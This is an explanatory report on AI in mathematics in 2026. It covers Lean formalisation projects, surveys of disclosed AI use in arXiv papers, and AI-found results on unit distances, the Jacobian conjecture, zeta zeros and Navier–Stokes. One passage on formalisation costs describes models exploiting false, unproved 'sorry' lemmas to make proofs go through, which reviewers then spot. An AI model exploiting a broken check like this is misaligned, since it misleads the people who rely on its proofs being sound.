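Neckrasov was the heaviest user the reporter met. He pays $200 a month for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and has it search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review his drafts. Before he asks for a proof, he decides the project's topic and methods, then tells the agent which papers to read and which approach to follow. The proofs it returns therefore count as guided answers on the scale of autonomy.

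Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that some mathematicians used AI to do in a day what would once have taken them weeks or months. But people are more likely to recall their best days than their average ones, so such reports do not show how much time AI typically saves.

### How people and models formalise a proof

A large formalisation project usually starts with a blueprint, which lists every statement in the proof and the statements it depends on. People split the proof into lemmas small enough to handle separately. They write each lemma's statement in Lean and put "sorry" where the proof should go. Lean accepts this placeholder with a warning, so one volunteer can use a lemma while another is still proving it. The formalisation is complete when no "sorry" remains.

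A model working on a lemma gets the statement, the blueprint's proof in ordinary language and the surrounding code. It writes a Lean proof, runs it and reads the error messages. A typical sequence might go like this:

1. The model cites a Mathlib theorem by the wrong name. Lean reports an unknown name, and the model searches for the right one.
2. Lean reports that the theorem needs a real number but the model has supplied a whole number, which Lean treats as a different type of object. The model adds a conversion.
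3. Lean reports one remaining goal, to show that a denominator is not zero. The model proves this, and Lean accepts the lemma.

The messages identify exactly where the model's current attempt fails, but they do not supply the idea of the proof. The model can make many attempts before a person has to read anything.

A public discussion from January 2026 shows how people and models share the work. Tao (2026), in *Update on tertiary estimate projects*, divided one proof into 14 tasks for volunteers. A number is highly abundant if its divisors add up to more than those of any smaller number. For example, 12 is highly abundant because its divisors add up to 28, while those of any smaller number add up to at most 18. The volunteers had to show that the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n (12 when n is 4) is not highly abundant when n is above about 8 billion. The proof constructs a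 slightly smaller number whose divisors add up to at least as much.

One task was to prove that a product of five factors is at least 1 + 3.37ε − 0.01ε², where ε is a very small number. For such ε, the product is about 1 + cε, where c is the sum of the coefficients of ε in the five factors. Three of these coefficients are slightly less than 1, one is 3/8 and one is almost zero. Their sum is about 3.367, which is less than 3.37, so the claim is false. If the first three coefficients were exactly 1, c would be about 3.375 and the claim would hold.

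Pietro Monticone, a volunteer, doubted the constant 3.37 and gave the claim to Harmonic's Aristotle. Six minutes after raising the doubt, he posted Aristotle's proof that the claim was false. Tao replied that a smaller constant would do, and about an hour later Monticone submitted a proof for the task. By January 24, 17 days after Tao posted the list, volunteers had finished the argument except for a theorem about primes by Pierre Dusart that they took as given.

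### Sphere packing in five days

Before AI could do much of this work, human teams needed weeks or months. In late 2023 Tao and a group of volunteers took about three weeks to formalise a new proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets with unusually few different sums. Alex Kontorovich leads a larger project on the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. He said in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that software engineers with a few free hours at weekends would each take on one goal, and that the project advanced "slowly but surely".

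The sphere-packing problem is to find the largest fraction of space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. In eight dimensions, an arrangement called the E₈ lattice fills π⁴/384 of space, or about 25%. Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 that no arrangement fills more. Her proof uses a theorem that any function with certain properties gives an upper limit on the density. She constructed a function for which that limit is exactly the density of E₈.

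Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalise this proof in March 2024. Over the next two years their team wrote a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean. In *Formalizing modular forms*, Loeffler (2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 the team invited AI companies to contribute. The start-up Math, Inc. sent a few small pieces and then nothing for a long time. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's agent, Gauss, completed the proof in five days in February 2026.

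Gauss's five days can't be fairly compared with the team's two years as a measure of speed, because Gauss started from the team's blueprint and code. The team had already chosen the definitions and found ways around gaps in Mathlib. For example, the proof needs integrals along paths in the complex plane, but Mathlib had the necessary theorem only for rectangular paths, so the team rewrote parts of the argument with rectangles. Gauss proved a case the team had not yet handled, in which the path is not rectangular and touches the edge of the region where the functions are defined.

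Math, Inc. then used Gauss on the proof for dimension 24. "In this case, we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else," Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American. Gauss produced about 120,000 lines of Lean, which have since passed verification. This is stronger evidence of what the agent could do alone, though the evidence comes from the company that built it. Gauss's success in dimension 8 also disrupted the plans of Hariharan and his colleagues, who had intended to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the work that Gauss finished.

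### From weeks to hours in a number theory project

Tao launched the Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory Network in 2025, within Kontorovich's prime number project. It works on estimates about primes in which every constant is an actual number. For example, θ(x), the sum of the logarithms of the primes up to x, differs from x by less than 0.00006% once x is above about 10 trillion. Proving such estimates takes a lot of tedious computation, and one arithmetic mistake can make all the later bounds untrustworthy. IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network*, the project's page at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, therefore calls the field an ideal use case for AI. Math, Inc. sponsors the project.

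In *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, Tao (2026) compares the goal to a living spreadsheet. If somebody improves one constant, AI tools should update and prove the estimates that depend on it within hours or days rather than years.

Early in 2026 the models still needed a lot of help. In February Kontorovich finished formalising a solution to Erdős problem 392 in about 700 lines. He had used Claude and GPT against each other, but both got stuck, so he had to work on the proof himself. Kontorovich estimated, in a thread begun by Tao (2026) in *Personal log*, that he, Claude and GPT had each contributed a third of the result.

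On June 21 Tao posted on the social network Mathstodon that over the past few weeks AI had needed only hours to complete almost every formalisation task he issued in the project, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*. Shortly before that, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had taken weeks to claim and finish such tasks.

Those weeks included time spent waiting for a volunteer, so the work itself probably sped up by less. In January, volunteers were already finishing some tasks within hours after Tao posted them. The clearer change is that by June the models rarely needed someone like Kontorovich to step in. At some point between February and June, then, AI began completing nearly every task as issued. Without success rates for the months in between, nobody can tell whether this happened gradually or in one jump. The tasks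 were also unusually suitable for AI, since an expert had broken the work into manageable pieces and the proofs were already known.

### The costs of faster formalisation

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that others can use the code. Tao distinguishes four levels of quality.

| Level | Main aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Code that people can reuse, maintain and apply widely | Mathlib |
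| Publication | A careful proof for a specific purpose | A published paper |
| Prototype | Fast development, with some parts improved later | The number theory network |
| Bare proof | Showing that the theorem is true | – |

Gauss's code for dimension 8 still needs much work to reach Mathlib's standard. It brought the project to 80,000 lines, which a later clean-up reduced to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues say generating the proof was easier than shortening it. Loeffler gives different figures, 200,000 lines reduced to 50,000, and calls the quality "not brilliant (but not terrible either)". Gauss often repeated similar passages instead of proving a shared lemma once. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and it also proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 and special cases of theorems already in Mathlib.

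Poorly chosen definitions and lemmas make code harder to reuse. Gauss introduced many small definitions without the supporting lemmas that would make them useful elsewhere. An expert who reviewed a formalisation by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found a similar problem. The natural lemma was that two quantities A and B are equal, but the agent proved only that B is zero if A is zero. That was enough for the theorem, but not for other proofs that need the equality.

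False statements are more dangerous, because if a person mistranslates a lemma into Lean and leaves its proof as "sorry", a model may use the false lemma to prove whatever it has been asked to prove. Tao says reviewers usually noticed at once because the proof was suspiciously easy. In a few cases they found the error only after later, difficult results also became mysteriously easy. The same tools are good at exposing such errors when a simple counterexample exists, as Aristotle did with the constant 3.37.

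Gaps in Mathlib can hold up both people and models. In January 2026 it lacked a general form of integration by parts, a standard calculus technique, which blocked at least two parts of the prime number project. Harald Helfgott, a number theorist, had Aristotle draft an older and simpler theory of integration as a stopgap while Mathlib's contributors built the general one.

As models write more code, people have more to read. In his June post, Tao said that AI proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones and that reading and organising them had become the new bottleneck. By November, AI had written a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably more than all the Lean that people have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

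### How many papers disclose AI use

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* measures how far AI use has spread beyond such projects. It covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on arXiv, the main public archive for new papers, between March 1 and August 20, 2026. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each paper for statements about AI use and had to quote the passage behind every answer. The model found 3,575 papers whose authors disclosed using AI. In 1,712 of them the use was "substantive", which includes constructing proofs, formulating problems and formalising or verifying results, but not editing, coding or literature search.

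The shares below are percentages of all mathematics papers posted in the period, and one paper can appear in several rows.

| Disclosed use | March | August 1–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Language and formatting | 3.1% | 14.3% |
| Code and computation | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Constructing proofs | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| Literature and references | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Formalisation and verification | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Formulating problems | 0.1% | 1.0% |

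Editing remained the most common disclosed use, but proof construction grew fastest, about tenfold. Literature search was the most common use in the interviews at the congress, yet only 524 papers, or 1.6% of the total, mention it, which suggests that disclosed use is well below actual use. Authors may not think a search is worth acknowledging, and some may prefer not to mention AI at all.

Disclosed use of AI varied widely by field. Authors reported substantive use in 13.1% of papers in metric geometry and 11.7% in combinatorics, but in only 2.2% of those on partial differential equations and 1.9% in numerical analysis. The models may be better at some fields' problems, or researchers in those fields may be more willing to try AI or to disclose using it, but the survey cannot separate these explanations. Repeated use was also rare, since 84% of researchers named on a paper with substantive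 use were named on only one such paper.

The survey's claims about solved problems need more caution than its counts of disclosures. It lists 717 named open problems in the papers with substantive use and labels 71% of them fully resolved, based on the papers' own descriptions. But the oldest problem it lists as resolved is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, and the list also includes Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a standard result since the 1950s. The model seems to have misclassified new work on known theorems as solutions to open problems. Volunteers are still checking a sample of the model's answers by hand.

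The monthly figures show whether adoption came gradually or all at once.

| Share of papers in 2026 | March | April | May | June | July | August 1–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any disclosed AI use | 4.7% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 14.9% | 24.1% |
| Substantive use | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 14.1% |

Substantive use grew along a steepening curve rather than in a single step. It rose every month, by between about 30% and 95%, and steady growth of 59% a month would have produced the same overall increase. Growth did speed up, since the two largest proportional increases came last. The rise from July to August looks like a jump in percentage points because the share nearly doubled, adding almost as much in one month as its entire July level.

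Changes in disclosure could make the growth in AI use look faster than it was. In June 2026 the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics called for openness about AI use, so some authors may have started to report what they were already doing. The true share of papers written with AI is therefore probably higher than the survey's figures throughout.

The interviews are consistent with wide but still limited use of AI. In July, when the congress took place, about one paper in seven disclosed using AI and one in fourteen disclosed substantive use. Even Neckrasov, the heaviest user interviewed, wanted AI to help him "process my own ideas faster, rather than replace my own ideas".

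## Which results of summer 2026 did AI find on its own?

Between May and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced solutions to several problems that specialists had worked on for decades. People most often name these results as the turning point in AI mathematics. The companies released much more evidence about whether the results are correct than about whether the AI found them alone.

### The unit distance problem

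In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair includes two points.

Erdős improved on this by picking a longer distance that occurs often in the grid, then shrinking the grid until that distance became 1. For example, a grid point has eight others at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2² and each of those points is 1 unit away along one axis and 2 units away along the other, in either direction.

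| Squared distance | Prime factors | Points at that distance | Pairs in a large grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4 | about 2n |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | about 4n |
| 65 | 5, 13 | 16 | about 8n |
| 1,105 | 5, 13, 17 | 32 | about 16n |

Each new prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of pairs, but it also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be bigger. The best choice gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, and the C/log log n term shrinks to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

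On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The first explicit value of δ was about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin of Princeton University raised it to 0.014, and by July the best value was about 0.036. A theorem from 1984 implies that δ cannot exceed 1/3.

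### Why number theory produces more unit distances

5 is prime among the ordinary whole numbers, but it factorises as (2 + i)(2 − i) if we allow i, the square root of −1. Similarly, 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a number at distance √65 from zero. Each prime has two factors to choose from, so there are four such products. These four, together with the results of multiplying each by −1, i and −i, are the 16 points in the table.

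A number field is a larger system of numbers, made by adding roots such as i or √3 to the fractions. Its degree, D, is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. Numbers of the form a + bi have degree 2, and those of the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3 have degree 4. In a field of degree D, a prime can split into as many as D factors, which form D/2 pairs. Tao's blog post *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) gives a rough calculation for t primes, each of size about T:

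1. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^(Dt/2) different numbers at the required distance from zero.
2. The set of points has to be large enough to make use of them, so n is about T^(Dt/2).
3. The number of pairs is then about n × 2^(Dt/2), which equals n^(1 + log 2/log T).

Erdős kept the degree at 2 and used more and more primes. This made T grow, so the extra exponent, log 2/log T, fell towards zero. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow, so T and the extra exponent stayed the same.

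The calculation is optimistic because numbers in these fields may factorise in more than one way, so some choices do not produce a usable number. In badly chosen fields, this loss outweighs the gain. But Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build infinite sequences of fields in which the loss stays limited, and the model used their construction.

### How the model found the proof

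OpenAI had been testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom et al., 2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then used Codex to improve the exposition. Alon, Bloom and seven other outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version with their comments.

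One of them, Arul Shankar, studied the model's record of its reasoning. The model had tried ideas from many areas of mathematics and spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture was true. Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically.

Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree as a new ingredient. Mathematicians had already used Golod and Shafarevich's fields to build codes and sphere packings, but those are high-dimensional problems, where such fields are a more natural choice. Sawin explains that an expert might have given up on the approach in the plane because any single field gives the same bound Erdős found, so there is no sign that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered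 it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

Other researchers have since simplified and extended the argument. Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough, and Anthropic's model Mythos found a more elementary construction with a weaker bound. Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues used growing degrees to show that another well-known conjecture on sums and products is false for real numbers. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance proof that takes two older theorems as given. An independent version that relies on the same two theorems is more than twice as long.

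### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. At each point, a table of derivatives gives how fast each output changes as each input changes. The determinant of this table, called the Jacobian, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions near the point. If the Jacobian isn't zero, the map can be reversed close to that point. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether such a map always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere.

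The map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) fits the conjecture. The first output has derivatives 1 and 2y, and the second has derivatives 0 and 1, so the Jacobian is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1. The inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample on X that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It turns x, y and z into three outputs:

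- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

One of the two things to check is that the map sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse.

| Point (x, y, z) | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 12/8 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

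The other is that the Jacobian is constant. The calculation is short when x = 0.

| Rate of change of | as x changes | as y changes | as z changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| f₂ | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
| f₃ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row has only one nonzero entry, so the determinant is 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2, whatever y and z are. When x is not zero the entries are longer, but everything except −2 still cancels. Computer algebra software can confirm this almost instantly. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the whole argument in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated July 20.

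Finding such a map is much harder than checking it. For polynomials of degree 7 in three variables, the Jacobian can have degree 18, which gives it 1,330 coefficients. All but one must be zero, so there are 1,329 equations to satisfy and only 360 coefficients to adjust in the three original polynomials. Tao makes a similar count, with slightly different figures, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) and concludes that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

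Tao's post also explains why the map exists. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), for example, can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic in three ways, depending on which root goes with the linear factor, so multiplication sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if the linear factor's root differs from the quadratic's roots, a small change to the cubic cannot mix them up, so near any such pair the product still determines the factors. Multiplication of these pairs is therefore reversible near every point but not as a whole. The hard part is restricting it to a set of pairs that polynomials can match exactly with ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that one such set works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

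At first, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether Claude had reasoned in this way. Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and when a former student sent him the counterexample, it was "not at all clear" to him how Alpöge had found it. He then showed in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) how someone could have found one with very elementary mathematics. With Claude's help, Gao constructed further examples in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026). The conjecture remains open for two variables.

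### OpenAI's ten results

On August 1, OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra, listed in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI said nobody had made progress on the main result for any of these problems in at least a decade.

Ehrhart's volume conjecture is about how large a convex shape can be if its centre of mass is a grid point and no other grid point lies inside it. In the plane, the largest possible area is 4.5, the area of the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The model's proof establishes the largest possible volume in every dimension.

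Another result settles Erdős problem 183, a question in Ramsey theory about how large a group must be to guarantee three people who are all related in the same way. With two kinds of relationship, such as friends and strangers, six people are enough. With three kinds, it takes 17. The model proved that with k kinds, the number grows faster than cᵏ for any constant c.

The model also constructed the first known group that is not sofic, which settled a central question in group theory, the study of symmetry. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes.

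SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the manuscripts fill 249 pages and that all ten formal proofs are public, with no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) left in the code. Anyone can therefore rerun the checks, but specialists still have to confirm that the formal statements match the intended problems. OpenAI named no outside referees in its announcement.

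OpenAI says that its system generated the mathematical arguments and that people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. It says the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) read this as up to $2,000 for each problem, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving.

### Hadamard matrices and the zeros of the zeta function

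A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The number of rows has to be a multiple of 4, except in the smallest cases, and mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every multiple of 4. Nobody had found one with 668 rows.

Nechita (2026) reports in *New Hadamard matrices* that Alpöge announced a Hadamard matrix of size 668 and matrices for every other missing size up to 2,000. A computer can quickly check the size-668 matrix by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows, but the number of ways to fill the grid has more than 130,000 digits. Alpöge described the work as weekend fun with two named people and Claude, so it counts as joint work unless he shows that Claude found the construction alone. The new matrices leave the general conjecture open.

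The zeta-zero result is much better documented. The Riemann zeta function equals zero at infinitely many points, which determine how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros relevant to primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this bound to 67.2%.

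Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all failed. When he asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are separate runs of the model with their own tasks. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed suggestions, 30 tried and failed to develop new ideas, 13 checked the arguments and two helped write the paper. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement such as "keep going".

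The proof combines recent work by four mathematicians with a paper by Enrico Bombieri from 2000. Roughly, zeros on the line and zeros off it contribute with opposite signs to a certain expression, and Claude used averages to bound how many must be on the line. In the simplest inequality of this type, the square of the sum of k nonzero numbers is at most k times the sum of their squares. If the sum is 10 and the squares add up to 20, then k must be at least 100/20 = 5.

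The rise to 67.2% does not mean that Claude was two thirds of the way to proving the hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would allow rare exceptions, because exceptions can make up 0% of an infinite set. Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof, and the full Riemann claim came later.

### How much the companies disclosed

A dash means that the published accounts described above give no figure.

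| Result | Who chose the problem | Human help with the mathematics | Attempts and computation | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | OpenAI, in a test on many Erdős problems | None reported | Generated in one shot, total number of problems not given | Nine outside mathematicians, Lean |
| Jacobian | Akhil Mathew suggested it to Alpöge | Unclear, though the prompt included encouragement | – | Outside mathematicians, Isabelle, Lean |
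| Ten results | OpenAI | None in the arguments, according to OpenAI | About $2,000, failures not given | OpenAI staff, Lean |
| Hadamard matrices | – | Joint work, shares unclear | – | Any computer can |
| Zeta zeros | Sumner set the hypothesis, Claude turned to the related question | Mostly encouragement | 650 failed ideas, 31 million output tokens | Two Anthropic mathematicians, two outside experts, Lean |

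The case for autonomy is strongest for the unit distance and zeta-zero results, although the evidence about the prompts comes from the companies. In the zeta-zero work, Claude moved to a question that nobody had asked it. The ten results were also autonomous if OpenAI's brief account is right. The Jacobian counterexample may well have been too, but its three formulas could have come from either a short prompt or a long conversation full of hints.

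None of these results shows how often AI succeeds. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, points out that the result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The count of 650 failed ideas covers only one session on one problem.

### Were these only counterexamples and known methods?

Timothy Gowers misheard the news about unit distances and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved the next day to learn that the model had disproved it. He reasoned that a model might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea.

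Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no answers, an expert without them could try all 2ᵏ combinations. Ten answers would mean about a thousand combinations, and 30 about a billion. For the unit distance problem, he thinks a short list of hints would give an expert most of the proof: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try fields of increasing degree with small primes. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on the related problem of how many different distances must occur would need a much longer list.

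Wood believes that if a suitable group of experts had looked for a counterexample a month earlier, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's proof. But she adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group. Bloom says one person would have needed a lot of time, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith in number fields, and enough knowledge of them to finish the argument. On this view, the model's advantage was its ability to keep working on the problem, combined with very broad knowledge.

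Much good human mathematics also combines known methods. Daniel Litt compares the disproof to two celebrated human proofs, of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture, which also settled well-known problems with fairly short, clever arguments. The unit distance problem stayed open despite wide attention. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. The Jacobian conjecture was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century, according to an article quoted by Human Progress. Both problems look easier now that they have answers, and Tsimerman warns against calling a proof obvious after the fact.

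The August results weaken the part of the objection about counterexamples, because at least four of OpenAI's ten results are general theorems. A limit on the volume of every convex shape, or on the density of every sphere packing, cannot be proved by finding a single example. The part about known methods holds up better, since Anthropic itself describes the zeta-zero proof as a combination of earlier work.

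Litt works in algebraic and arithmetic geometry. He says many people in the field work on long programmes rather than single problems, and that its well-known questions usually need new theory. In May he wrote that AI had had minimal impact there and that he did not expect this to last. Two months later the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, was disproved by an explicit counterexample rather than a new theory.

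## How were the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs produced and checked?

In autumn 2026 AI systems produced proofs of some of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Until then mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Lean has accepted proofs of two more, but the institute has not yet recognised either as a solution.

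| Date in 2026 | Problem | Claim | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes | A smooth force can make a smooth flow break down | Lean accepts a proof, which differs from the written one |
| October 6 | About 4,000 problems | Solutions or progress in 372 groups of results | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |
| October 26 | Kakeya conjecture | True in every dimension | Published for experts to check |
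| October 26 | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False | Published for experts to check |
| October 26 | Yang–Mills theory | Exists in the mathematical sense | Proof withheld |
| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis | True | Several proof checkers accept the proof, no full explanation yet |

OpenAI made all of these claims except the last, which came from Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude.

### What OpenAI proved about fluids

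The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, relating the acceleration at each point to pressure, viscosity (internal friction) and outside forces. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blow-up.

A much simpler equation shows how this can happen. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x². At time t it equals 1/(1 − t), so it reaches 2 at time 0.5 and 10 at time 0.9, and becomes infinite at time 1. In a fluid, viscosity works against such growth by smoothing out differences in speed.

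The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and a proof of any one would settle it. Versions A and B state that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in a pattern that repeats in every direction. Versions C and D state that, in the same two settings, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In this proof, the fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite. The result doesn't show whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

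The force has to be smooth because an infinite force could trivially produce infinite speed. In the simple equation, suppose a force f also acts, so that x grows at the rate x² + f. Anyone can pick a path for x that becomes infinite and work out the force it needs, but most choices fail:

- If x = 1/(1 − t)², it grows at the rate 2/(1 − t)³, while x² is 1/(1 − t)⁴. The force has to make up the difference, which becomes infinite at time 1.
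- If x = 1/(1 − t), the growth rate and x² are equal, so the force is zero.

OpenAI's proof needs a similar cancellation throughout the fluid. The terms for acceleration, pressure, viscosity and the transfer of momentum all become huge, but they add up to a smooth force. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand. Its energy can stay finite because the fast region shrinks. For example, halving the width of a ball of fluid and doubling its speed would halve its energy, since its mass falls to an eighth and the square of its speed quadruples.

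### The human programme behind it

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's agents and a rival team both relied heavily on a method by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most researchers used computer simulations to look for blow-ups. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found one this way for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but the walls of the cylinder holding their fluid helped cause it. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa began developing methods that needed no computer. By 2023 he and Córdoba had proved that a version of the Euler equations can blow up under a rough force.

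Their method adds infinitely many layers, each a smooth flow with a smooth force, but an infinite sum of smooth things can be rough. For example, the waves cos x, (cos 2x)/2, (cos 4x)/4 and so on are all smooth, and their sum is finite everywhere. But each wave has a maximum slope of 1, so the slopes do not shrink and the sum has no slope at any point. To satisfy the official problem, someone had to find layers whose forces add up to a smooth force.

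Tristan Buckmaster of New York University began using the method about a year before OpenAI's announcement, working with Alpöge and several AI models. On August 15 they proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force, according to Scientific American, and a week later they had a Lean proof. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

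### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

By OpenAI's account, the work took less than a week:

1. On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set a model that had been in training since August 28 to work on all the open ones, as well as some easier problems.
2. They gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others.
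3. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force.
4. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
5. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to other groups.
6. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of around 10,000 had a proof. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version.

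The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many as Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost at several million dollars.

Whether this proof was autonomous depends on what counts as a hint. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so people may have contributed no mathematics. But they decided that the Euler solution made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, and they used Codex to combine ideas from separate groups. They also told some agents to look for a breakdown, which gave those agents part of the answer, although they gave other groups the opposite instruction.

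### The dispute over credit

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. They had not solved Navier–Stokes, though they said they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version. When they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress, they hurried to publish their Euler result and two others just before midnight on September 7. Buckmaster apologised for the writing in one of the papers, which he called "AI slop". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours after the papers were published.

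Buckmaster had used OpenAI's models in his research. He suggested that the company's researchers or agents might have benefited from that work, but said he did not know whether they had. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before publication, or that anyone accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

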